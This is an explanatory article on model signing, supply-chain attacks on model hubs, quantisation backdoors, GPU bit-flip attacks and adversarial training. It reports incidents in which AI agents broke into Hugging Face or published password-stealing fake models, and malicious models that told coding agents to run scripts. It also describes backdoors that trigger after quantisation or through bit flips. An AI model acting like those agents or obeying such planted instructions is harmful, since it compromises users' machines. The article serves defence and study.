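The method depends on publishers behaving alike on all the registries. Its results call for some caution, because the tests also found a small but significant change on Docker Hub after PyPI's 2018 decision, which should have had no effect there. Hugging Face had too few signatures to include in the before-and-after tests, so the study's implications for models are extrapolated from other software. Still, the gap between 97% and 1% is too large for these problems to explain, and a model hub that wants signatures will probably have to require them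 or apply them automatically.

### Signing on the model hubs today

NVIDIA has automatically signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue with OMS since March 2025, and the catalogue marks signed models with a badge. The signature identifies NVIDIA as the publisher, but another company may have trained the model. For example, one of NVIDIA's illustrations shows the badge on Llama 3.1, which Meta made. A user who checks the signature against NVIDIA's certificate can confirm that NVIDIA released those files, but has to trust that NVIDIA received the right ones from Meta.

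Google's open-source security team prototyped a different arrangement on Kaggle, Google's platform for sharing models and datasets. As OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes it, publishers upload a model as usual. Kaggle then acts as the identity provider, obtains a short-lived certificate in the uploader's name, signs the model and records the signing in Sigstore's log. It also checks the signature and displays the result, though users can repeat the check themselves.

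This makes signing effortless, but users must trust the hub. If intruders controlled Kaggle's upload system, they could change a model before the hub signed it, or sign their own model in somebody else's name. Model signing eliminates the risk of a compromised distributor only if the publisher signs before uploading, with an identity that the distributor doesn't control, so CoSAI goes too far in writing that signing eliminates this risk completely. The log would record a false signature made on Kaggle, but the victim would have to notice it.

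In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent system broke into Hugging Face. The company found no sign that the attacker had tampered with public models, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). If most of the models had carried their publishers' own signatures, users could have checked for tampering themselves.

Hugging Face still offers signed commits but doesn't require them. According to Hugging Face's *Signing commits with GPG*, a publisher creates a key with GPG, an older signing program, and uploads the public half to their account. The site then marks each signed commit as verified or unverified and leaves unsigned ones unmarked. Someone who took over the account could presumably add their own key and get the same "Verified" mark. A publisher can also add an OMS signature to the repository as an ordinary file, and users can check that signature without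 relying on the site.

A git commit includes a digest of the whole directory, so a signature on the latest commit covers every file. Schorlemmer and colleagues incorrectly describe the signature as covering only the changes in that commit. If somebody adds an unsigned commit on top, the newest version has no signature.

NVIDIA, which has experience of signing, agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Huang (2026), NVIDIA's chief executive, promised to improve safety and model evaluation on the site, which hosts more than three million models, but he didn't mention signing.

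### Three incidents from late 2026

Whether a required signature would have stopped an attack depends on who requires it. A hub could refuse any upload that its uploader hasn't signed, or a user could refuse any model not signed by a publisher on an approved list. Three recent cases on Hugging Face show how different these rules are.

On 26 November 2026, a researcher at the Malspark project scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. Düzgün (2026) reports in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* that the scan found five malicious models from two accounts, with 2,428 downloads in total. All five used GGUF, a popular file format for running language models at home. The scan looked for only two ways of abusing that format, so it would have missed models that were malicious in other ways.

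Two of the models contained a hidden program that gives an outsider control of a Windows computer. The account that uploaded them later changed both to urge users to start the program. The other three directed AI coding agents to download and run a script. Hugging Face has since disabled all five, but Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, found a copy still available on Ollama, another distribution site.

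A hub rule would not have stopped any of this, since both accounts could have signed their own uploads, including the later change. A log would at least have kept a dated record of each version. An approved list would have blocked all five models, but it would also block models that some people want for legitimate reasons. The five were advertised as "uncensored", and people who want a model without its original maker's restrictions can't expect that maker to sign it. The list would also block 4-bit copies made by honest volunteers.

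The security company JFrog described a stranger case that month. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), an AI agent opened an account on 24 November and published what looked like a small tuned version of Llama, but the files contained a program for stealing passwords and keys. The agent tested the program on its own machine and so published its operator's secrets. Five hours later, the same account, now renamed, published a second fake model, and Hugging Face gave no warning about it. The site disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

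An agent that can open an account and upload a model can also sign one, so a hub rule requiring signatures would have delayed the attacker by only a few seconds. The certificate might have helped investigators if it had included the account's permanent number, which stayed the same when the display name changed. A user who accepted only Meta's signature would have been safe, but the model was presented as somebody's modified version of Llama, and users of such versions don't expect Meta to have signed them.

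The third campaign was larger. Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories from seven accounts, most of them posing as small test versions of Qwen2, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Antipov (2026), in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*, reports more than 32,000 downloads in total, 28,412 of them from a single repository. That repository contained no model and installed a program that mined cryptocurrency on the victim's hardware. Some versions also gave the attacker remote access. Pluto estimates that the main wallet took in about $5,000, and warns that the number of downloads is not the number of infected servers.

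An approved list would have worked best here. Someone who wants a plain Qwen2 model for testing has no reason to accept it from a stranger, and could have required Alibaba's signature, provided that Alibaba signs the real one. A hub rule would again have done little. After Hugging Face removed the first accounts, the attacker returned within days with 19 more repositories, and new signing identities would have been as easy to get as new accounts. A hub could slow this down by checking who its publishers are, but the protection would then come from the identity check, and the signature would only record the result.

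The Qwen2 and JFrog attacks could work when the user had allowed the model's own code to run during loading. Hugging Face's software leaves this permission off by default, but some models need it. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) is the first large study of this practice on Hugging Face and similar hubs. An organisation that can't restrict all its models to approved signers could start with the ones that need this permission.

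### Scanning the files

Malware scanning partly makes up for what a signature doesn't check, because a scanner examines the files' contents regardless of who signed them. Hugging Face uses several scanners, including one from Cisco that checks every public file uploaded to the site. Plushcap's *Hugging Face and VirusTotal collaborate to strengthen AI security* describes continuous checks of more than 2.2 million repositories against VirusTotal's database of known malware.

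Hugging Face's automatic checks missed the most popular of the fake Qwen2 models. According to Antipov, the site's scanners from JFrog and another security company, Protect AI, checked for known malware and dangerous file formats, but the attacker had written new code in ordinary Python. Düzgün found that antivirus programs didn't detect the hidden program when it was compressed. Scanners are better at catching copies of old attacks than new ones, and they are of little use against a backdoor in the weights, which contains no malicious code.

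Signing makes a scan more useful by recording which files it covers. A company can scan a model once, sign the manifest together with the result, and let its servers run only files that match. If a new scanner later finds a problem in that model, the digests show which servers have the model. CoSAI wants the hubs to check signatures when models arrive too, and to reject models containing files that the manifest doesn't list.

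### Signed claims about training and testing

An attestation is a signed statement about an artefact, and it can cover more than the digests of its files. CoSAI sorts attestations into three types. An integrity claim gives the model's digest, as an ordinary model signature does. A provenance claim describes the process and inputs that produced the model. A property claim states a property of the model itself, such as its score on a test. Each claim ends with the words "as attested by identity A".

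SLSA, a set of rules for recording how software was built, grades these records, called provenance, by how hard they would be to fake. At the first build level, the producer supplies the record, which may be unsigned. At the second, a hosted build service creates and signs it. The third also requires the service to isolate builds from each other and to keep the signing key from the people whose software it builds. For a model, the training platform, rather than the engineer who ran the job, would sign the record of which code and data went in.

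A high SLSA level makes the record more believable, but it doesn't mean that the training described was sound. A platform could truthfully record that an engineer trained a model on poisoned data. SLSA also suits software better than models, because another engineer can often rebuild a program from its source code and compare the result bit for bit. Repeating a large training run would be very expensive and would rarely produce identical weights.

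CoSAI grades an organisation's signing practice on its own scale. At the first level, organisations sign models as finished objects. At the second, they link signatures into a chain, so that a company that fine-tunes a model can show which signed model it started from. The third adds structured attestations about training, testing and compliance, and software that enforces rules on them, such as refusing any model trained on data from an unapproved source. If the maker of the base model didn't sign it, the chain is missing its start for everyone who builds on that model.

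CoSAI also recommends signing as early as possible. If a laboratory first signs a model on the day of release, an insider may have altered it in the weeks since training ended, and the signature will cover the altered files. If the training platform also signs the model, the laboratory can compare the two signatures.

### Why a signed claim can be false

A valid signature shows who made a claim and that nobody has changed it, but the signer may still be lying or may have measured the wrong thing. CoSAI therefore goes too far in saying that consumers who trust the signer and find the signature valid "can believe the information contained in the attestation". CoSAI itself accepts that a signed claim can turn out to be false, and says consumers should then trust the signer less. That gives an established company a reason to be careful, but it hardly deters someone who opens a new account for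 each attack.

Suppose a developer signs a statement that an image classifier has 55% robust accuracy under a named attack with a stated budget ε. The user can be sure who reported the figure and which files it describes. But the figure is only an upper bound on the model's robust accuracy within that budget. A better attack may later lower it, and the signature would remain valid. The developer may also have chosen a weak attack to get a higher figure.

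Claims are most useful to users when somebody else can check them. Anyone with the files and the test images can rerun the attack. An outside evaluator can also sign the result under its own name, which is better evidence than the developer's word. A claim that a model was trained only on licensed data is much harder to check, because outsiders seldom have the data and can't identify its sources from the weights.

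## Which files, copies and running models a signature covers

A signature covers the exact bytes that the publisher signed, and a successful check shows only that the files matched those bytes when the verifier read them. A user who has checked a model may still run it inside somebody else's code, or may be running a compressed copy that the publisher never saw. The weights can also change after a server loads them into memory. In all these cases, an attacker can change the model's behaviour without forging a signature.

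### Files outside the signature

Besides the model, a language model application contains a wrapper and a configuration file. The wrapper is code that puts the user's question into a prompt, sends it to the model and formats the answer. The configuration file holds the wrapper's settings. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) examines what a malicious developer could do by changing only these two files. In the paper's scenario, the developer takes a trustworthy model, leaves its signed weights unchanged, and adds a doctored wrapper and configuration file. The developer then uploads the bundle to Hugging Face or GitHub as a demo, and other developers copy it into their products.

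After the model produces an answer, the doctored wrapper changes it only if two conditions hold. The wrapper must contain a hidden marker whose keyed hash, a digest that only the holder of a secret key can compute, matches a value in the configuration, and the wrapper's own digest must match another value there. To anyone inspecting the configuration, both values look like meaningless strings, and a scanner that examines each file separately has little to find.

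The researchers tested this attack on fifteen models, using seven standard datasets of text and image tasks. The altered answers were harmless and usually had a banner added at the top. On the five newest models, the change appeared in 91% to 100% of cases. Testing fifteen models adds less evidence than it might seem to, because the attack is ordinary code that runs outside the model and hardly depends on which model it is.

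When the researchers signed and checked the weights but not the wrapper or configuration, the attack still succeeded in 75% to 82% of cases on the same five models. It's unclear why the success rate dropped at all, because checking the weights doesn't involve inspecting the wrapper or filtering the answer. Arif and colleagues attribute figures below 100% to formatting, parsing and filtering by the defences, but that doesn't explain this drop. The safer reading is that signing only the weights gives no protection against this attack.

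Arif and colleagues argue from the design that signing the whole release and verifying it at inference, when the application runs the model, would block the attack, but they didn't measure this. The argument is sound if the user requires the right party's signature, since the malicious developer could sign the doctored bundle too. Many wrappers also begin as unsigned example code.

An outsider normally can't carry out this attack, because the wrapper needs the secret key to compute the keyed hash. The attacker keeps the key out of the published files, so somebody has to supply it on the machine where the application runs. A wrapper that didn't need the key would work anywhere but would be easier to spot.

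Arif and colleagues propose a filter for applications whose wrappers keep changing after release. The filter removes comments and the spaces at the start of each line from the live wrapper, hashes what remains, and compares the result with a trusted digest. Removing the comments and spaces keeps harmless reformatting from triggering the filter. In Python, however, those spaces determine which lines belong to a condition or a loop, so an attacker could change what a Python wrapper does without changing its digest. OMS avoids this problem by hashing the exact bytes.

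### Copies that somebody else converted

People who run language models on their own computers usually download a quantised copy in the GGUF format, often from a volunteer, instead of the weights that the publisher signed. The publisher's signature doesn't cover this copy. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, asked whether a third party could repeat the conversion and get the same file. If so, anyone could confirm that a copy is genuine by comparing its digest with that of the repeated conversion.

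The usual conversion program, llama.cpp, splits the weights into blocks. For each block it chooses a scale s and stores each weight x as a small whole number q, so that s·q is close to x (some formats also add an offset). It searches for the scale that gives the smallest total error. The quantised file Q therefore depends on more than the source weights W:

Q = T(W, θ, C, M; E)

T is the conversion. θ is the recipe, which sets how many bits each part of the model gets. C is an optional calibration file, which records how much each weight matters when the model processes sample text. M covers the tokenizer, conversation template and other non-weight parts. E is the environment, including the version of llama.cpp, the compiler and the type of processor.

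In August 2026, Liu and Tsai selected the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face and excluded two that had no weight files. For each of the other 198, they examined one file's header and the repository's description page. None disclosed enough for someone else to re-derive the file under the study's protocol. The protocol required a record of the environment, and GGUF has no field for one, so few files could have passed. The description pages could have included this record, but only 19 named the llama.cpp release and none gave the full environment. The source weights and any calibration file were available for up to 148 of the 198.

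Files that score zero on this measure may still be reproducible. Liu and Tsai chose four repositories from a volunteer who discloses more than most, and tried to rebuild a 4-bit and an 8-bit file from each. They compared the weights but not the header, where llama.cpp records file paths from the volunteer's computer. They reproduced one of the eight files using only the description pages. After supplying two missing settings, they reproduced seven bit for bit on x86, the processor type in most PCs and servers, and five on arm64, the type in recent Macs.

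One missing setting was the recipe. The pages named only a standard format, but the volunteer had kept some parts of the newer models at higher precision. The researchers tried to rebuild all 23 versions of the smallest model that the volunteer had published. They matched none of them with the named formats, then matched all 23 with the actual recipes, which they read from the headers of the published files.

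The other was floating-point contraction, which concerns how a processor calculates a·b + c. It can round after the multiplication and again after the addition, or do both operations in one step and round once. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and calculates 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02. The exact product is 1.0201. A computer that rounds it to 1.02 before subtracting gets 0, while one that rounds only at the end gets 0.0001. When llama.cpp compares two scales that are almost equally good, a difference this small can change which one it chooses, and therefore which numbers it stores for the block.

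Ordinary x86 builds of recent llama.cpp releases already leave contraction off in the conversion code, so on x86 the researchers only had to add the recipe. On arm64 they also had to turn contraction off. Two of the 8-bit files still differed there, in all-zero blocks, which the two processor types store as different bytes with the same numerical value. The 4-bit file that failed on both processor types came from an older release, which tailors its code to the processor of the machine that builds it. The researchers tried six configurations without finding the one the volunteer used.

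Turning contraction off has almost no downside. In a test on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 0.06%, which is within the margin of error. A proposal to turn contraction off by default in llama.cpp was still open in September 2026.

The calibration file is harder to replace. The researchers recomputed one from the same model and sample text, but none of its 186 entries matched the original exactly. The typical difference was only about 0.005%, but using the new file changed 141 of the 335 arrays of weights in the quantised model. A volunteer who wants others to check a copy must therefore publish the calibration file.

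### Why signing the copy is not enough

A volunteer who converts a model to GGUF can sign the resulting file, which lets users confirm who made it. The signature doesn't prove that the file is a faithful conversion of the original model, because a volunteer who added a backdoor could also sign the file with a valid signature.

Liu and Tsai propose that the volunteer sign a record of all the inputs, including digests of the source weights and calibration file. Other people would repeat the conversion and publish signed results in a transparency log, so users would only have to look up the result. One honest person who repeats the conversion correctly is enough to expose a false copy, if correct conversions always produce the same file.

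If honest conversions differ, a mismatch no longer proves tampering. Liu and Tsai tested whether statistics could distinguish tampering from honest differences in the 4-bit version of the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Changing a stored number by one step typically moved the weight by 0.27 standard deviations, while the weights affected by contraction typically moved by 0.014. Their test could detect randomly placed changes once they affected about 0.2% of the weights. About two million changes could therefore go undetected, and more if the verifier has to allow for a wider range of environments.

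A targeted attacker needs to change far fewer numbers. The researchers altered only those that represent a single word, each by too little for the test to detect, and the model completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". The attack worked on two of the three prompts they tried. An exact comparison would have detected even one changed bit.

Re-deriving only a random sample of the file takes less work, but it often misses small changes. Suppose the file has N blocks, the attacker has altered m of them, and the verifier recomputes k blocks chosen at random. The chance of missing all the altered blocks is at most (1 − m/N)^k, which is no more than e^(−km/N). For a 95% chance of detection, k must be about 3N/m. A model with seven billion parameters has about 27 million blocks of 256 weights, so if the attacker has altered 100 of them, the verifier must recompute about 800,000. The verifier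 also has to download the entire source to check its digest, which removes much of the saving.

### Source weights built to misbehave after quantisation

Repeating the conversion from the original model catches a volunteer who tampered with the converted file, but not a publisher who planted the problem in the original. In *Mind the Gap*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) built models that behave well at full precision but misbehave once converted to GGUF.

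The attack exploits rounding. If a format rounds weights to the nearest tenth, 0.26 and 0.34 both become 0.3, and an attacker can move a weight between them without affecting the quantised copy. The attacker first trains a model to misbehave and works out how far each weight can move before it rounds differently, then trains the model to behave well again while keeping every weight within its range. The bad behaviour disappears from the published weights but returns when someone rounds them.

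The popular GGUF formats make these ranges hard to calculate, because llama.cpp chooses a block's scale from all the weights in that block, so moving one weight can change how the others round. Egashira and colleagues froze the weights that most influenced the scales and let the others move only towards their rounded values. In a test with fixed scales, about 80% of the weights kept the same stored number, which was enough for the attack to work.

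The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B and a common 4-bit format. The researchers trained a separate model for each kind of misbehaviour.

| Share of responses | Original model | Attacked, full precision | Attacked, 4-bit copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code with no security flaw detected | 71.5% | 99.9% | 20.0% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 0.7% | 1.4% | 24.2% |
| Answers that mention McDonald's | 0.1% | 0.6% | 86.9% |

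The attacked model wrote safer code than the original at full precision, so a user who tested only that version would have had reason to prefer it. In another experiment on four small models, jailbreaks succeeded at most 15% of the time at full precision and 75% to 94% of the time after 4-bit quantisation. An attacker can also target nine GGUF formats at once with a single model, although the effect is then usually weaker.

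Re-deriving the quantised copy doesn't expose the problem here, because nobody tampered with the conversion. Anyone who repeats it gets the same harmful file with a matching digest, and the publisher's signature on the source is also valid. Finding the problem requires examining or testing the quantised copy, since testing the source reveals little about how the copy behaves.

Egashira and colleagues found that adding a little random noise to the weights before quantising them is a promising defence. It restored the original level of code security, but the right amount of noise varied tenfold between two models, and too much made the model worse. Nobody can re-derive the quantised copy, either, unless the person who converts the model records the noise. The attack may not be easy to reproduce. Liu and Tsai ran the published code on a model with half a billion parameters and didn't get a working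 backdoor, though their attempt was preliminary.

### Checking at the right moment

Companies that serve models to many users start and stop copies as demand changes. KServe is an open-source platform for doing this on Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across a group of machines. Each time KServe starts a copy, a program called the storage initializer usually downloads the model from a storage service or model hub and passes it to the server that answers requests. Kubernetes can check a signature on the server's software before starting it, but that check doesn't cover the model files. At that point Kubernetes has only the model's address, and whoever controls the storage can still change the files.

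In *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, Kliukovkin (2026) proposes checking the model inside the storage initializer, the last part of the platform that handles every downloaded byte. KServe's developers were still reviewing the proposal when the study appeared. The proposal's threat model covers an attacker who may control the remote storage or the network, but not the cluster of machines, the service's settings or any other program in the model's pod (a set of programs that Kubernetes runs together).

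The operator can write the expected digest into the service's settings, require an OMS signature from a named signer, or do both. A signature alone leaves the service open to rollback, in which an attacker supplies an older version signed by the same publisher, and to substitution of a different model from that publisher. Kliukovkin therefore proposes that the settings state the model's name and, where possible, its version. A fixed digest prevents rollback because only one set of files matches it, but the operator has to update it with every release. The proposal leaves open how a verifier should learn that a signed version is out of date.

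The verifier should also fail closed, meaning it blocks the model whenever it can't complete the check. An attacker who controls the storage can delete the signature, so a verifier that accepted unsigned models would offer no protection. For the same reason, Kliukovkin would block the model if the verifier crashed or couldn't reach the service that specifies which keys to trust. The attacker can then stop new copies of the model from starting, but the operator doesn't serve a tampered one. The proposal also includes a mode that only warns, for use while an operator introduces signatures, but this mode doesn't protect the service.

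Files can still change after they pass the check and before the server reads them. The initializer puts the verified files on a disk volume that the programs in the pod share, so a malicious program there, or an employee with permission to run commands in the pod, could alter them. KServe gives the server read-only access, but this doesn't by itself stop other programs in the pod from altering the files. If the server crashes and restarts, it reads the files again without a new check, because the initializer runs only when the whole pod starts. Another tool, Sigstore's model validation operator, has a prototype mode that keeps re-checking the files.

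Kliukovkin also measured how much time the hashing would add. Downloading 140 gigabytes, about the size of a 70-billion-parameter model stored at 16 bits per weight, took 37 minutes on the test machine. Hashing the data during the download added less than 0.1%. Hashing it afterwards added 53%, or almost 20 minutes, because the machine had only 32 gigabytes of memory and had to read the whole model from disk again. For a 14-gigabyte model, hashing afterwards added 7%.

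The machine's slow disk affected both figures. The download ran at about 63 megabytes per second, and a single processor core can hash several times faster. On much faster hardware, hashing could slow the download unless the program spread the work over several cores. The experiment also did not include the signature check, which may involve contacting outside services for keyless signatures.

An operator can avoid the separate download by packaging the model as a container image, the format Kubernetes uses for software. The settings then contain the image's digest, which Kubernetes tools can in principle check before anything starts. Once a machine has the image, it can start another copy of a 140-gigabyte model in 12 seconds, compared with 41 minutes for a fresh download. But the first download of the image takes about twice as long as downloading the model from ordinary storage, and current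 checking tools need extra configuration to find the digest of a model packaged this way.

### Changes in memory

To run a model, the server copies the weights from disk into memory, usually GPU memory. They can stay there for weeks, and the signature on the files doesn't reveal whether the copy in memory has changed. An attacker who controls the operating system can overwrite that copy directly. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) also warns of bugs that corrupt GPU memory and of malicious devices that access it without going through the main processor.

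Rowhammer attacks change memory without writing to it. Memory chips store bits as electric charges in closely packed rows. As *SBFA* (2025) explains, a program that repeatedly activates one row can disturb the rows beside it enough to flip some of their bits. The attacker has to run a program on the same machine but doesn't need permission to access the model.

Changing one bit can be enough to damage a model. In a 16-bit floating-point number, flipping the highest exponent bit turns a weight of 0.5 into 32,768, which can far outweigh the other values in the calculation. *GPUHammer* (2025) reports the first Rowhammer attack on NVIDIA GPUs with GDDR6, a common type of graphics memory. According to Tom's Hardware's *New 'GeForge' and 'GDDRHammer' attacks can fully infiltrate your system*, a single flipped bit cut one model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%.

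Attackers can also change a model in ways less obvious than breaking it. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) describes earlier attacks in which researchers planted a backdoor by flipping one bit and jailbroke language models by flipping several. Some of these studies simulate the flips in software, where researchers can choose any bit. A real attacker can flip only the bits that are vulnerable in a particular chip, so simulations tend to exaggerate the danger.

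Three Rowhammer attacks presented in 2026 can compromise more than the model. GDDRHammer and GeForge use bit flips on the GPU to reach the main processor's memory. Schneier notes in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* that both need the IOMMU, which restricts the memory a device can access, to be off, as it is by default. A third attack works with the IOMMU on and gives the attacker full control of the computer, so the attacker could alter the verifier as well as the model. heise online's *GPUBreach* reports that Google paid the researchers only $600 for discovering this third attack, which suggests that the company doesn't consider it a serious threat.

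### Checks on the GPU and attestation by hardware

If a server checks the files on its main processor and then copies them to the GPU, an attacker has time to change them in between. Spoczynski and Melara of Intel propose hashing the weights on the GPU, as Gan and Ghodsi's Sentry does. This closes the gap if the program hashes the copy in GPU memory that the model will use. The program can also repeat the check while the model is running, and in one of Spoczynski and Melara's examples it does so every 30 seconds.

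The example loader in Spoczynski and Melara's paper hashes the file on the GPU, then reads it from disk again into ordinary memory. An attacker could swap the file between the two reads, so this code still has the gap that the design is meant to remove.

Even with repeated checks, an attacker could change a weight just after one check and restore it before the next. Hashing the weights also misses changes to other data in memory. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* studies bit flips in the KV cache, where a server keeps intermediate results for text it has already processed. Servers often share these results between requests that begin with the same text, so one flipped bit could affect many answers while every weight stayed correct.

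An attacker who controls the operating system can make a software verifier report success whatever it finds. Hardware attestation addresses this by relying on the processor, which runs a virtual machine in memory that the rest of the system can't read or change. The processor hashes the virtual machine's software as it loads and signs the hash with a key that depends on a secret inside the chip. Someone elsewhere can verify that signature using the manufacturer's certificate and compare the hash with the one they expect. If the software in the virtual machine also hashes the model, it can include the model's hash in the signed statement.

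Intel's version of this technology, TDX, protects virtual machines on the main processor. Most of a large model's computation runs on a GPU, so the protection has to extend to the GPU and its connection to the main processor. Intel designed the TDX Connect extension to do this. Spoczynski and Melara list hardware attestation and tamper-proof checking as future capabilities that depend on it.

With attestation, the user has to trust the chip's maker instead of the server's operator. An attacker who extracts a chip's signing key or compromises its firmware can produce false attestations. Like a signature, attestation doesn't show that the model is safe. If nobody can re-derive a converted copy, the hardware could still confirm which program made it and from which source. According to Liu and Tsai, this wouldn't expose source weights built to misbehave after quantisation.

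### Models behind an API

A customer who uses a model through an API never receives its files, so they have nothing to hash. The provider can publish a signed manifest, but the customer can't tell whether the server is running the model the manifest describes. Every published signature would remain valid even if the provider switched to a smaller or more heavily quantised model, or an intruder replaced the weights.

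Customers can send the same test questions every week and compare the answers. This may reveal a large change, but it can't show that the model is the same, because the questions are unlikely to contain a backdoor's trigger. Different answers don't prove that the model has changed either, since providers often use some randomness when generating text.

Liu and Tsai point to several methods that could offer more. In one, the provider publishes a cryptographic commitment to the weights and attaches a zero-knowledge proof to each answer. The proof shows that the answer came from those weights without revealing them, but producing it takes far more computation than running the model. In another method, TOPLOC, which takes less computation, the provider returns a compact fingerprint of the model's intermediate calculations. A checker who has the weights can repeat the calculation and detect a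 different model, a lower precision or an altered prompt. Other researchers have made the calculation repeatable bit for bit, so a checker can compare the results exactly.

If a model's weights are public, a customer with enough hardware could use TOPLOC or repeat the computation exactly to check that a hosting company is running it. Only the provider or an auditor with access to the weights could do this for a secret model. An ordinary customer would have to rely on zero-knowledge proofs or hardware attestation, if the provider offers them, and would need to know which commitment or digest to expect. An outside evaluator could include that value in a signed test report, so that customers could confirm they are using the model the evaluator tested.

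These methods cover the model's answer as it leaves the server. Many people use a model through another company's application, which can change the answer before showing it. Arif and colleagues altered answers from GPT-5.4-mini in this way, without access to OpenAI's servers.

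## How adversarial training works

A model can pass every signature check and still misclassify an image that someone has altered slightly. Adversarial training addresses this by changing the weights, so developers have to do it before they sign the model.

### Why small changes can fool a model

The simplest case is a linear classifier, which multiplies each input value by a weight, adds the results and a constant b, and chooses a class by the sign of the total. Suppose there are two input values, with weights w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5. For x = (0.6, 0.4), the total is 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.3, so the classifier correctly chooses the positive class.

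An attacker who can change each value by at most ε reduces the score most by lowering the first value, which has a positive weight, and raising the second, which has a negative one. The score then falls by 2ε + ε = 3ε. In general, the largest possible drop is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, written ε‖w‖₁. The score is still 0.15 when ε = 0.05, but when ε = 0.15 it drops to −0.15 and the classifier chooses the wrong class. The score reaches zero at ε = 0.1, so no smaller change can alter this prediction.

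An image has far more values to change. Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of colour photographs, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in total. Suppose every weight has a size of 0.01, the colour values run from 0 to 1, and the attacker can change each by 8/255, which a person would barely notice. Each change moves the score by about 0.0003, but together they move it by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.017, so a model can cope well with noise and still be easy to attack.

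Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that this is the main reason neural networks are vulnerable. Designers build networks from parts that behave almost linearly because this makes them easier to train, although the networks as a whole aren't linear. When the researchers attacked a truly linear classifier for distinguishing handwritten 3s from 7s, its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%.

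The explanation is less certain for deep networks. A common type of network computes a different linear function in each of many small regions of the input space. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the path from an image to its adversarial version crosses many of these regions, and presents this as a refutation of the explanation. But neighbouring regions can have similar slopes, so the network could still behave almost linearly along a path that crosses many of them.

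### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for weights that give a low average loss on the training examples. Adversarial training looks for weights that give a low average loss after an attacker has made the worst allowed change to each example. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, expressed this as a min-max problem:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎∼D [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

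Here y is the correct label for the input x, and δ is the change the attacker adds. The condition ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε means no single value in x changes by more than the budget ε. The inner max selects the allowed change that gives the highest loss. E is the average over examples drawn from D, the distribution of the data. The outer min selects the weights θ that make this average as low as possible. Nobody knows D exactly, so the training program averages over the training set.

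For a linear classifier, the inner maximum has an exact formula. If the labels are y = 1 and y = −1, the worst change always reduces y(w·x + b) by ε‖w‖₁. With the usual logistic loss, adversarial training minimises the average of log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b))). The ε‖w‖₁ term resembles weight decay, a common penalty on large weights. But Goodfellow and colleagues point out that, unlike weight decay, the term can lose its effect once the classifier gets examples right by a wide margin.

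A deep network has no such formula, so the training program has to search for a damaging change.

### One-step and many-step attacks

The quickest search is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input once, then changes every value by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL(f(x; θ), y))

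In the two-value example, the signs are (−1, +1), so FGSM finds the worst change. In a deep network, the gradient can change between x and x + δ, so the change FGSM finds may be far from the worst.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. It usually starts from a random change within the budget, then repeats:

δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(∇L(f(x + δ; θ), y)), −ε, ε)

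The step size is α. The "projection" in projected gradient descent is clipping, which brings any value that exceeds the perturbation limit back to that limit. Despite the word "descent", the attack moves towards a higher loss.

Goodfellow and colleagues also used FGSM for training, giving equal weight to the loss on clean images and on attacked ones. This cut a digit classifier's error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size left the error rate above 86%. However, they tested the model with the same kind of attack they had trained it on. Mądry and colleagues later found that networks trained with FGSM had no robustness to PGD when the perturbation budget was large.

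### The full training loop

Training with PGD puts the attack inside the ordinary training loop:

```
set the weights θ to random values
for each epoch (one pass through the training set):
    for each batch of inputs x with correct labels y:
        δ ← random values between −ε and ε
        repeat K times:
            g ← gradient of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) with respect to δ
            δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(g), −ε, ε)
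            adjust δ so that x + δ is still a valid image
        θ ← θ − η · gradient of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) with respect to θ
```

The program runs a new attack on the current model for every batch, because an attack on the earlier weights may no longer work. It trains the model to give each altered image its original, correct label.

When the program updates θ, it treats δ as fixed, even though the worst change depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this if δ is the exact worst change and the loss is smooth. Neither condition holds for a typical network, so Mądry and colleagues relied instead on experiments in which the loss on attacked training images fell steadily.

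"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" describes adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8 on the 0–255 colour scale and seven steps of projected gradient descent (PGD), each of size 2. The paper then tests the finished model against attacks that use full knowledge of its weights.

| Attack on the trained model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 56.1% |
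| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |

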